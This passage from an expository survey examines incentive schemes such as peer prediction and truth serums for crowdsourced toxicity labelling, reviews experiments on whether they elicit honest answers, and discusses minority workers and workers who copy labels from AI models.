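Zhang and Schoenebeck propose adding random noise to everyone's score before ranking the workers. The noise makes the extra variation from lying matter less, but the lower average still counts against the liar. They prove that enough noise makes honesty pay under a single prize if every lie lowers the liar's average score. In the example with 50 workers, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 removes the advantage of always saying "toxic". It also reduces the scores' sensitivity by more than a third, so the requester needs a larger prize to get the same effort. In their simulations,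 paying by rank was still cheaper than proportional pay with the noise added.

Spreading the money more widely also weakens the incentive to gamble. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) uses a rule that pays each worker a fixed sum for every other worker she outscores, and half that sum for a tie. Someone who always says "toxic" would outscore an honest rival only about a third of the time, while an honest worker would do so half the time, so she would earn less by lying.

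Stochastic dominance doesn't guarantee honesty when pay depends on rank. Workers' scores are related because each depends on other workers' labels, and a lie can change that relationship. A worker who lies could therefore be less likely to reach any given score but more likely to finish ahead of the others. Zhang and colleagues leave designing a scheme that prevents this as an open problem.

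## Experiments on whether the payments change what people report

In theory, the schemes described so far pay workers more for answering honestly. Testing this on people is hard, because an experimenter who doesn't know what workers think can't tell whether a change in their answers makes them more honest. If a bonus lowers the share of "toxic" labels, careless workers may have started reading the comments, or honest ones may have started hiding minority opinions.

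To tell whether payments make answers more honest, some experimenters use tasks to which they know the right answer. Others ask questions on which people lie in a predictable direction, such as whether they have ever cheated. Experiments that do neither can show that answers changed, but not whether they became more honest.

### A game with secret candy

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) gave players the information they were asked to report, so the researchers knew exactly who was lying. They recruited 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers for 861 online games about Halloween. In each round, a group of children, played by the workers, visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. Each child secretly receives either M&M's or gummy bears, with a 20% chance of M&M's at one type of house and a 70% chance at the other. A clown then asks the children which candy they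 got and pays each child based on what the whole group reports.

The same players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw how many of the others had claimed each candy in earlier rounds. They earned $1 plus their average reward per round. The researchers tried four versions of Jurca and Faltings's scheme, which includes the 2005 peer-prediction scheme as a special case. They also tried a flat payment for people who played alone.

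| Payment rule | Reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's match pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Three players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Four players, a lone dissenter gains | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game ended with everyone honest |
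| Four players, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game ended with everyone honest |
| One player, flat pay | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first two rules, at most about 5% of games ended with everyone reporting honestly. When both matches paid the same, players settled on reporting gummy bears, and some said afterwards that they had noticed this candy was more common. The four-player rules stopped groups from settling on one answer but didn't lead them to report honestly. Under the rule that rewards a lone dissenter, more than half of the players chose almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do.

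This is the best evidence that people find uninformative equilibria in practice, but the game made them unusually easy to find. Players had the same partners for the whole game, saw what those partners claimed, and read instructions that presented false claims as acceptable. A worker who labels comments for a changing set of unseen peers would find it harder to coordinate. Telling the clown the truth also took no effort, so the game did not test the main weakness of flat pay. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where answering honestly takes much more work than answering strategically. Their comparison with flat pay is also imperfect, because the flat-pay players had no partners to observe.

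### Counting, classifying and forecasting

Bonuses for agreement can improve work when nothing pushes workers towards a common wrong answer. Huang and Fu (2013) had workers count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching a random peer raised accuracy more than a bonus for matching the known answer.

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested the effect of such a push. Mechanical Turk workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers first read that similar images contained 60 on average, a false hint that tempted them to guess high. Others read a correct hint of 34 or no hint. The researchers aimed for about 100 submissions in each of 14 combinations of hint and payment. The table shows how far the average answer was from 34.

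| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for a "reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for matching a peer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 cent, plus a peer truth serum bonus | Not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

With the false hint, the peer truth serum cut the error by 85% compared with flat pay, though the figure in the paper's abstract is "up to 80%". But the experiment used a simplified version of the serum, in which matching a peer near the "current average count" paid 1 cent and matching on any other number paid 6 cents. The researchers knew which answer should pay less because they had planted the bias, whereas a requester would have to estimate this from the labels.

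The size of the gain is also uncertain. Faltings and colleagues promised workers 5 cents up front under flat pay but only 1 cent under the bonus schemes, so the schemes may have attracted different workers. When the researchers offered a flat 1 cent instead, the error with the false hint was 2.8, and the error under the serum was about 72% lower than that. The serum's advantage over a plain bonus for matching narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers ran the payment schemes one after another rather than assigning workers to them at random, and all workers counted objects in the same photograph.

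The Bayesian truth serum did worse than flat pay with every hint. The share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, and the share who thought the instructions were clear fell from 95% to 78%. Faltings and colleagues had copied their description of the serum from an experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in which it seemed to help. That experiment compared many financial and social incentives for classifying a website's content. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 schemes, reports that the serum's description raised accuracy more than a bonus based on a proper scoring rule did. Faltings and colleagues instead say that schemes based on agreement worked best, and that thinking about other people's answers made workers more objective. The same description accompanied some of the best results in one experiment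 and the worst in the other, so its effect must depend heavily on the task or the workers.

### Understanding the rules

If workers don't understand a payment rule, its equilibrium may not predict what they do. Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2016), in *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, tested whether workers understood their scheme by asking 223 Mechanical Turk workers to advise a fictional student, Sam, who has to grade an essay A or B. The scheme works like the peer truth serum and pays Sam more for matching another grader on a rarer grade. In one version, Sam thinks the essay deserves an A, only 20% of essays get an A, and the other grader has a 40% chance of agreeing with Sam. Matching on an A pays $5 and matching on a B pays $1.25, so Sam earns an average bonus of 0.4 × $5 = $2 for reporting an A and 0.6 × $1.25 = $0.75 for reporting a B. Workers earned 30 cents,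 and 30 cents more for correct advice with a reasonable explanation.

Many workers may recommend honesty because it sounds right, regardless of the payments. To control for this, the researchers showed about half of the workers a version that turned the rewards into penalties, so that lying paid best.

| Scheme | Recommended honesty when it paid | Recommended honesty when lying paid |
|---|---|---|
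| Higher pay for rarer matches | 80% | 47% |
| Earlier scheme by Radanovic and Faltings | 50% | 41% |

Workers' advice clearly changed with the incentives under the simpler scheme but barely changed under the other, which compares several pairs of graders. Even under the simpler scheme, nearly half of the workers recommended honesty when it cost Sam money. We can also learn little from the experiment about how honest the workers themselves would be, because they had no opinion of their own to report and the researchers told them to assume that everyone else was honest.

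Lehmann describes an experiment that tests effort more directly. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) asked people to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one. Participants could see a marble from the true box if they did an additional task for no extra pay. One group earned a flat fee, another bet on the right box, and a third bet on how other participants would answer. The researchers explained the payoffs in full and didn't say that honesty was best. People who bet on their peers did the additional task more often than those on flat pay, but less often than those who bet on the right box. This is good evidence that payments based on peers can motivate effort, though guessing about marbles is much simpler than labeling comments.

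In a larger study, Karger and colleagues (2021) gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people from Prolific. Those paid according to how well they predicted the answers of a group of expert forecasters were significantly more accurate than those on flat pay, and about as accurate as those paid according to the real outcomes. Because the experts had their own incentive to be accurate, this scheme is more like a spot check by a trusted reader than a comparison with other workers. Mandal and colleagues (2020) tested several versions of peer prediction on Mechanical Turk workers who made forecasts, and found no significant differences in accuracy. But Lehmann points out that every group did worse than random guessing, so the workers had no useful knowledge for any scheme to draw out.

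### Promising people that honesty pays

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the Bayesian truth serum on thousands of Mechanical Turk workers. In one experiment, 3,854 workers flipped a coin five times in private and earned 5 cents plus 1 cent for each head they reported. All of them also forecast how many heads everyone would report. About half were told that researchers at MIT had developed "an algorithm for detecting truth telling", and that the top third of scorers would receive an extra 50 cents. Tails made up 43% of reported flips without the serum and 47% with it, which closed more than half of the gap to the 50% expected from honest workers.

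A similar experiment with 3,007 workers and dice also found less exaggeration under the serum. One group could see the current score of each possible answer before choosing. Its reports of individual rolls were not significantly more honest than those of the serum group that saw no scores.

These results show that something made workers more honest, but it can't have been the serum's equilibrium. The serum relies on people's opinions being correlated, and coin flips are independent, so a worker who understood the formula would have had no reason to report a tail.

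The workers had instead read a promise that honesty would pay. Prelec suggested that researchers could make this promise without explaining the formula, and nearly all studies of the serum have done so. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that such studies test only whether people believe the promise. The promise would work equally well if the researchers calculated no scores. In the coin experiment, workers who believed it had good reason to be honest, because claiming five heads earned only 2.5 cents more on average than an honest report, while a one-in-three chance of 50 cents is worth about 17 cents. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that when workers saw no scores, the threat of a truth-detecting algorithm may explain the result, and that "an angry god" might have worked as well.

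The promise also isn't strictly true, because no researcher can guarantee that other people will be honest or that the theory's assumptions about their beliefs hold. Lehmann warns that participants may stop trusting such assurances if researchers overuse them. This is a bigger problem for requesters than for researchers who run a single survey, because someone who labels comments every day can compare bonuses with other workers and may find that a different strategy pays better.

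### Lies in a known direction

Few people falsely confess to misconduct, so a rise in confessions suggests greater honesty. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. One group read that the serum rewards truthful answers and received a link to Prelec's paper. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers gave the rewards to charity on the participants' behalf. That group admitted to slightly more misconduct than the others. In a similar experiment by Loughran and colleagues (2014), people who were promised rewards for truthful answers reported a greater willingness to commit offences such as drunk driving.

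Confessions may increase without becoming more accurate, since someone who fears a lie detector may also confess to borderline cases. Lehmann notes that the survey of psychologists also undermined its promise that honesty pays. It asked participants what share of offenders would admit to each practice, which implied that the researchers expected some people to lie.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) checked honesty more directly by showing people a list of names and technical terms, some of them invented, and asking which ones they recognised. Any claim to recognise an invented item was therefore wrong. People who received the promise claimed fewer invented items and were better at telling real items from invented ones. When the researchers paid participants for each item they claimed to recognise, people without the promise claimed many more invented items. The promise removed almost all of this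 increase.

In another of their experiments, people said how much of their earnings they would give to charity. Those who had to give the money donated 44%, while those who answered a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. The promise lowered the hypothetical figure to 47%, closing about nine tenths of the gap. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when students voted on donations to public goods. On average, 40% voted in favour when the donation was real and 81% when it was hypothetical, and the promise lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. Warning people about the tendency to exaggerate worked as well as the promise. The promise affected only women and people without experience of such studies, which is discouraging for requesters who rely on experienced workers.

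### Opinions without a known answer

For a typical toxicity label, requesters know neither the worker's opinion nor the direction of any lie. Schoenegger (2021) had the same problem when asking Prolific participants seven questions from published philosophical and psychological studies, on topics such as torture, free choice and the nature of truth. Participants who were told that the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honest answers responded significantly differently from those on flat pay on four of the seven questions. This doesn't show that their answers were more honest, because they also predicted how others would answer and could earn a bonus, and either might have changed their responses.

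Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the study with 706 new participants and tried to separate these explanations. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal's reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data. Everyone received £1.15, rated their agreement with the same seven statements from 1 to 7, and forecast how others would answer. The four groups differed as follows:

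| Group | People | When they made forecasts | Chance of a £1 bonus | What they read about the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 178 | After all their own answers | No | Nothing |
| Extra money | 185 | After all their own answers | Yes, for the top third | It rewards "quality" |
| Forecasting | 173 | Alongside each answer | No | Nothing |
| Bayesian truth serum | 170 | Alongside each answer | Yes, for the top third | It rewards truthful answers |

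The serum group didn't differ significantly from the flat-pay group on any of the seven items, though one item had a p-value of 0.007006, just above the threshold of 0.007. But the main test exaggerates differences, because it used one group's answers as the standard and ignored chance variation in them. When Schoenegger and Verheyen used tests that allow for chance in both groups, no two of the four groups differed significantly on any item.

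The researchers had expected an average effect of 0.1 on Cramér's V, a scale where 0 means that two groups give identical answers. They found 0.087, compared with 0.117 in the 2021 study. Because of random variation, groups of this size with identical opinions would average about 0.1 under the main test. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the serum changed anyone's answers. It could still have missed a modest effect, because the planned sample of 333 people per comparison included both groups, while the main test's statistical power came from only one. Schoenegger and Verheyen don't rule out smaller effects or effects on other kinds of question.

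Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) also found no difference when they asked people about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages. They then repeated the survey with one answer already selected, which tempts people to leave it unchanged. People who received the promise and serum payments kept the selected answer slightly less often than people on flat pay. This suggests that the promise helps when people are tempted to give a particular wrong answer, as they were by money in the coin game and by embarrassment in the survey of psychologists. The philosophical statements offered no such temptation, and neither do most toxicity labels under flat pay. On such tasks the promise could help only by making people read more carefully, which none of these survey experiments measured directly.

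In a third experiment by Frank and colleagues, 1,904 workers chose their own pay, from 10 cents to $1, for a quiz on US state capitals. Fewer workers asked for the full dollar under the serum, and more asked for 80 cents when they could see the scores. The researchers suggest that these answers were more informative, but nobody knows what an honest price would be, so the change doesn't show that the answers were better.

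Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) had the same difficulty when they used choice-matching to ask residents of Warsaw how much they would pay for new solar panels. Participants also chose how much of a budget to spend on planting trees, and the outcome depended partly on the choices of people who had given similar answers about the panels. Participants with this incentive reported a higher willingness to pay than those without it. However, the scheme assumes that people who value the panels more also want to spend more on trees. Only 54% of participants believed this, and 25% believed the opposite, so the scheme may have given many participants a reason to lie.

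### Separating the promise, the money and the forecasts

Extra money alone doesn't seem to explain the serum's effects. Frank and colleagues added control groups to all three of their experiments, with pay raised to match what the serum groups could expect, and found no increase in honesty. In the replication by Schoenegger and Verheyen, the extra-money group's answers did not differ significantly from the flat-pay group's on any of the seven items, even though participants in the extra-money group had read that the bonus depended on quality.

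There is weaker evidence that forecasting other people's answers changes what workers report. Thinking about others' views could make workers reconsider their own, which a requester who wants first impressions might not welcome. In the replication, the forecasting group differed from the flat-pay group on one item, about whether truth means correspondence with reality, but only in the test that exaggerates differences, and the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Forecasting also can't have caused the result of the coin experiment, because both groups made forecasts, and only after reporting their flips.

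That leaves the promise as the most likely cause of the effects in the coin and dice experiments. It removed more than half of the exaggeration there, while the honesty oath removed about a fifth in a similar coin game. The comparison is rough, because the oath came with no bonus and workers in the oath game could gain much more by lying.

There is little evidence that the serum's scores change behaviour without the promise. In an experiment with 27 people, Weaver and Prelec showed participants their scores after each answer and said nothing about honesty. The participants claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests that they were learning from the scores, but practice at spotting invented names could have had the same effect.

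Radanovic and colleagues used the peer truth serum for peer grading in a real class, and Timko and colleagues (2023) used it to collect personal information from online workers. Both teams told participants about the scheme's basic features. According to Lehmann, both found small but significant improvements in data quality, although it isn't clear how well participants understood the scheme.

Recent studies have done little to fill these gaps. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) used a simplified Bayesian truth serum to collect opinions about fairness, with a $5 "honesty bonus" for the top 10% of participants, but it did not study the scheme itself. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) tested a new scheme for rankings on simulated agents and on an existing dataset of people's sushi preferences. In the simulations, honest rankings earned more. For the sushi data, the paper compared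 payments for the recorded rankings with payments for random ones. Lehmann objects to any test on existing data because the people who supplied the answers never faced the payments. Such tests can show that a scheme would reward honest answers, but not that it would lead people to give them.

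## Workers whose honest opinions differ

In the toxic-comments example, every worker reacts to a given comment with the same probabilities, so no worker consistently disagrees with the crowd. Lehmann notes that peer prediction similarly assumes that workers' signals have a common cause, as when a good paper gets many favourable reviews. Reactions to insults are less uniform. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that non-Black workers are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that LGBTQ+ people and young adults are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. A requester who wants a filter to protect particular groups most needs the opinions of people in those groups.

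### A minority in the toxic-comments example

Suppose a fifth of the workers find a contested comment toxic with probability 0.1 and a mild one with probability 0.5, the reverse of the usual pattern. The contested comments might be jokes in slang these workers use, and the mild ones might include polite condescension that other people miss.

These minority workers find 35% of comments toxic. An honest minority worker and an honest majority worker match on 50% of shared comments, but on 57.5% of different comments. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, which subtracts the second kind of match from the first, the minority worker earns an average of −0.075. She would earn 0.075 by reversing every label. If the requester draws peers at random from the whole crowd, honesty earns her

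0.8 × (−0.075) + 0.2 × 0.075 = −0.045,

and reversing every label earns 0.045. A worker who guesses earns zero.

The minority also weakens the incentive for everyone else, because an honest majority worker's average score falls from 0.075 to 0.045. To cover 10 cents of reading effort, the requester must now pay $2.22 per point instead of $1.33. At that rate, an honest minority worker puts in 10 cents' worth of effort per comment and earns 10 cents less than someone who guesses.

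If all the minority workers reverse their labels, every worker's average rises to 0.075, so no worker has a financial reason to object. But the share of workers who call a contested comment toxic rises from 42% to 58%, so a majority vote in a large crowd would give the opposite verdict on every contested comment.

Not every unusual opinion creates this problem. Call a worker's gap the probability that she finds a contested comment toxic minus the probability that she finds a mild one toxic. The average score is

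2 × 0.375 × 0.625 × worker's gap × peer's gap.

The gap between the share of contested comments a worker finds toxic and the share of mild ones is 0.4 for the majority and −0.4 for the minority. A worker who is hard to offend, and finds 20% of contested comments and 4% of mild ones toxic, has a gap of 0.16. Paired with a majority peer, she earns 0.03, which is less than a typical worker, but she still earns the most by being honest. Shnayder and colleagues make the same point about correlated agreement, which works even when workers differ, as long as the signs in the delta matrix are the same for every pair. Lying becomes profitable when a worker's gap has the opposite sign to her peers'.

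### How the other schemes treat the minority

Suppose all workers know about the two groups and which one they belong to. A minority worker who finds a comment toxic infers that it is probably mild, and lowers her estimate of the share of peers who will call it toxic from 27% to 21%. If she finds it harmless, she raises her estimate to 30%.

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) allows workers to revise their beliefs in different ways, but with two labels it requires at least that holding an opinion raise a worker's estimate of how common that opinion is. The minority worker breaks this condition, because holding the opinion lowers their estimate.

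The table shows average scores when everyone else is honest and peers come from the whole crowd. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Scheme | Honest majority worker | Honest minority worker | Minority worker who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 (always "not toxic") |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme | 0.045 | −0.045 | 0.045 (reverses labels) |
| Peer truth serum, after subtracting 1 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.11 (reverses labels) |
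| Bayesian truth serum, information score | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 (reverses labels) |
| Correlated agreement, separate matrix for each pair of groups | 0.075 | 0.075 | −0.075 (reverses labels) |

Output agreement gives both groups an incentive to answer "not toxic". The two truth serums protect workers whose opinions are merely rare, but not a worker whose label tends to be less common than expected on the comments where she chooses it.

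In the last row, the requester knows each worker's group and uses a separate delta matrix for pairs from different groups. In that matrix, "toxic" from one group is positively correlated with "not toxic" from the other, so the requester counts those pairs as matches. Kong's determinant scheme, which ignores the direction of the correlation, also pays both groups equally, and the requester doesn't need to know each worker's group.

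A worker whose opinion is in the minority may not know it. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views (the false consensus effect), so she may well expect others to react as she does. If so, she will answer honestly and lose money without knowing why. If the requester dismisses low scorers, workers who share her opinion will be dismissed first.

### Why no scheme works for every kind of worker

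In *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, Radanovic and Faltings (2015) prove that no scheme can make honesty a strict equilibrium if there is no limit on how workers may differ, because two workers with different opinions can then face identical incentives.

A majority worker finds a comment toxic. She thinks it is 75% likely to be contested, and that a majority peer has a 40% chance of calling it toxic. A second worker is as likely to find any given comment harmless as she is to find it toxic. When he finds this comment harmless, he makes the same two estimates. Each report therefore has the same expected pay for both workers, so if "toxic" is strictly the best report for her, it is also strictly the best for him, even though his honest answer is "not toxic". In their proof, Radanovic and Faltings use a variant in which the two workers have the same reactions but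 opposite beliefs about how their peers react.

Comparing labels across many comments doesn't help, because his reversed labels would follow the same pattern as her honest ones. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as applying to schemes that collect only labels and whose designer doesn't know how workers' signals are distributed. But collecting forecasts as well wouldn't separate these two workers, since both would forecast 40%.

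A requester can avoid this result only by knowing something about the workers or ruling out some kinds of worker. Dasgupta and Ghosh, for example, rule out the mirror-image worker by assuming that workers' opinions are positively correlated. Miller and colleagues suggest modelling types of worker, such as fans of action films who dislike romantic comedies and people with the opposite taste. The requester would use past ratings to estimate each type's rating habits, as recommender systems do.

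Disagreement about what others believe is easier to handle. Qiu and colleagues prove that peer prediction can make honesty approximately the best choice even when their AI experts start with different beliefs, if the pool is large and its beliefs are representative. A lie designed to exploit one expert's beliefs then no longer benefits the liar. But a large pool doesn't help the minority worker in the toxic-comments example, whose average of −0.045 already reflects the whole crowd.

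Radanovic and Faltings offer a weaker scheme that rewards consistency instead of honesty. A worker labels a series of items without knowing which will be the last, and forecasts how others labelled each one. Her forecasts earn a quadratic score. She also gets a bonus unless her forecasts for two items she labelled the same differ by more than a random threshold. Someone who always swaps "toxic" and "not toxic" earns as much as an honest worker, but Radanovic and Faltings argue that honesty is the simplest consistent rule.

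The incentive to be honest can be very small. The minority worker's two forecasts, 21% and 30%, are only about 0.01 apart when measured as half the sum of the squared differences. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she could call every comment "not toxic" and lose the bonus about 1% of the time.

### Grouping workers by their reports

Agarwal and colleagues extend correlated agreement to workers who differ. In principle, the requester could estimate a separate delta matrix for every pair of workers, but the number of labels required would grow with the square of the number of workers. They sort workers into groups instead:

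1. The requester picks reference workers and has everyone else label some of the same items.
2. Two workers go into the same group if their labels relate to a reference worker's labels in nearly the same way.
3. The requester estimates one delta matrix for each pair of groups, including each group paired with itself.
4. Correlated agreement then scores each pair of workers with the matrix for their groups.

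In one example, four workers form two opposed pairs. The requester needs three matrices instead of six, and counts a disagreement between workers from different pairs as a match.

The guarantee is approximate because of two errors. The grouping error is the largest difference between the true matrix for two workers and the average matrix for their groups, measured as the sum of absolute differences over all entries. The learning error is the corresponding difference between the true group matrices and the estimated ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that switching from honesty to another strategy can raise a worker's pay by at most the sum of the two errors. Ignoring the items pays strictly less than honesty if an honest worker's average pay, scored with the exact matrices, is greater than that sum.

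In the toxic-comments example, the grouping error is zero with the two correct groups and about 0.20 if the requester puts every worker in one group. An error of 0.20 would make the guarantee worthless, because an honest worker earns only 0.075 even with the exact matrices.

The number of labels needed to sort workers into groups grows in proportion to the number of workers and to the square of the number of label options. Halving the error takes about four times as many labels. In the toxic-comments example, a new worker would have to label about 120 of the same comments as a single reference worker for the requester to put the new worker in the right group 98% of the time. That is feasible for a contractor who works every day, but not for someone who labels 20 comments and leaves.

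Agarwal and colleagues tested the grouping on eight existing collections of crowd labels, each with 10 to 766 workers, none of whom had been paid under the scheme. When the number of groups was 15% of the number of workers, the average incentive to lie was less than 20% of an honest worker's expected pay. This is encouraging, but 15% of 766 workers is about 115 groups, which is a lot to estimate. They also left out the learning error, because workers in these collections had too few items in common. All eight collections had reference answers, and some of the questions were factual, such as whether a bird is a duck.

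Grouping also doesn't distinguish a sincere minority from people who reverse their labels on purpose. A worker who shares the majority's opinion but swaps "toxic" and "not toxic" throughout will be grouped with contrarians and earn full pay, as the impossibility result implies. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a requester might instead group workers by demographics, which would need fewer labels. But workers' traits explained very little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings, so demographic groups might contain people with very different opinions.

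### Tastes that nobody shares

Some workers' opinions may be unrelated to anyone else's. Suppose a worker finds half of the contested comments and half of the mild ones toxic, for reasons of her own. Her gap is zero, so she earns zero under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme however she labels them.

The argument applies to any payment based on other people's reports. If a worker's opinion tells her nothing about those reports, the same report has the highest expected pay whatever she thinks of the comment. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) concludes that always giving that report pays at least as well as honesty. It can pay strictly more. Under the 2005 scheme with the quadratic score and majority peers, on every comment this worker would expect 0.62 for reporting "not toxic" and 0.58 for reporting "toxic".

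Miller and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming stochastic relevance, meaning that different signals lead to different beliefs about a peer's signal. They argue that when products differ in quality and raters' experiences reflect it, this assumption fails only by coincidence. Their argument is reasonable for product reviews, but a personal taste needn't reflect any shared quality.

A requester can sometimes link a private answer to other answers from the same person. *Personalized Peer Truth Serum for Eliciting Multi-Attribute Personal Data* (Goel and Faltings, 2020) does this for body measurements, where no two people share a task. Each person reports several measurements, and the scheme uses the correlations between them to find suitable peers. This works only if the private answer is related to something that other people report. Toxicity labels are rarely this private, but under any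 peer comparison a worker earns nothing for the part of an opinion that is unique to them.

### A fixed rule or a record of opinions

A requester can reduce the disagreement by asking a different question. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks for workers' own views, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply a rule the requester has written. To test the difference, they randomly divided 60 workers into three groups of 20 and had every worker label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

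| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines raised agreement. Workers who got only a short definition disagreed as much as those giving personal views, and about the same posts, so they were probably giving personal views too.

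A detailed rule also makes it much easier to pay for honest work. These figures imply that a worker who gave the less common label in the descriptive group had about a 36% chance of matching a peer, so a bonus for agreement would have encouraged her to hide her view. With the detailed guidelines, the chance was about 82%, and even plain output agreement would usually reward an honest answer. The requester can also use a written rule as the standard for golden questions. When workers disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the requester can correct either problem.

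But agreement about a rule doesn't make it a good one. Röttger and colleagues warn that the rule may disregard minority views if marginalised people don't help write it. A written rule's one advantage for them is that people can read it and object to it, whereas the data don't show when payments have discouraged minority labels. Rules also never cover every case, and they take a lot of work to write and learn. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021.

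The choice should depend on what the labels are for. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive instructions for a content moderation system, which is sensible because a platform has to apply one policy to everyone. A requester who wants to know how different people react needs descriptive labels, often from many workers. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 workers for only 15 examples.

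For descriptive labels, paying for correlation is risky unless the requester has enough data to group the workers. Flat pay with repeated questions and golden questions is safer. The golden questions can be extreme cases, where opinions differ less. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which views on sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in every country rated support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful.

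## Workers who copy answers from AI models

A label copied from a chatbot is a "cheap signal", an answer that a worker can get without judging the item. Checking for swear words gives another, but a chatbot's answer looks much more like a considered opinion. It also costs very little to get. *Artificial Effort* (2026), which tested AI models on tasks that economists use to measure human effort, found that a participant could profitably hand the work to a model.

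### Why copied labels score well

Suppose an AI model labels the comments in the toxic-comments example much as an honest worker would, calling half of the contested comments and a tenth of the mild ones toxic. Unlike a crowd of people, it gives every worker the same label for a given comment. Under correlated agreement, two workers who paste in its labels each earn 0.375, as much as the workers who labelled comments by their swear words, while honest workers each earn 0.075.

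Copying pays even if few others do it. A lone copier with honest peers earns 0.075, as much as if she had read the comments. If a fifth of the workers copy, a copier averages

0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.135,

while an honest worker still earns 0.075.

Real models can match the crowd even better than this. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers judged 900 replies from AI assistants, with about five workers per reply. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.58 against the workers' average rating, while individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others. A scheme that paid workers for being close to the average would have paid someone who copied o3's answers more than a typical honest worker.

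Spot-checks against trained readers' labels may not expose copiers either. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three PhD students, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), classified political texts using the same written instructions they gave to 13 AI models and 165 crowd workers. Most of the models agreed with the students more closely than the crowd workers did. If a requester had spot-checked the crowd labels against the students' labels, copying from an AI model would have improved many workers' results.

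### Why text detectors don't help

Software for detecting AI-written text looks for hidden watermarks, unusual word statistics or a resemblance to known AI output. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025), for example, compares people's written survey answers with AI-generated ones. Such software can't check a click on "toxic" because it contains no text to analyze, which is why reviewers caught the contractors OpenAI dismissed mostly through their written critiques.

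A requester can make copying less convenient. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for their crowd workers and added several checks for bots, but a worker can still photograph the screen with a phone. The remaining evidence of copying is the pattern of a worker's labels across many items and how that pattern relates to other people's labels and the model's.

### Comparing workers where the model gives the same label

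Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt correlated agreement so that it pays only for agreement that the AI model can't account for. Their method, conditioned correlated agreement, has five steps:

1. The requester has an AI model label the items, or a sample of them.
2. The requester sorts the items into piles by the model's label, such as one pile that the model called toxic and one that it called not toxic.
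3. Within each pile, the requester works out which pairs of labels count as matches, as in ordinary correlated agreement.
4. For each item, the worker gains a point if her label matches a random peer's label on that item, and loses a point if it matches the peer's label on another item from the same pile.
5. The requester averages the points within each pile, then averages the piles in proportion to how common each model label is.

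In symbols, let *z* be the model's label and *x* and *y* the labels of two honest workers. For each pile, the requester calculates

Δ(*x*, *y* | *z*) = P(*x*, *y* | *z*) − P(*x* | *z*) × P(*y* | *z*).

This is the delta matrix from ordinary correlated agreement, with a separate one for each pile. An honest worker with honest peers earns on average

Σ P(*z*) × (sum of the positive entries of Δ for that *z*),

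where the sum runs over the model's labels.

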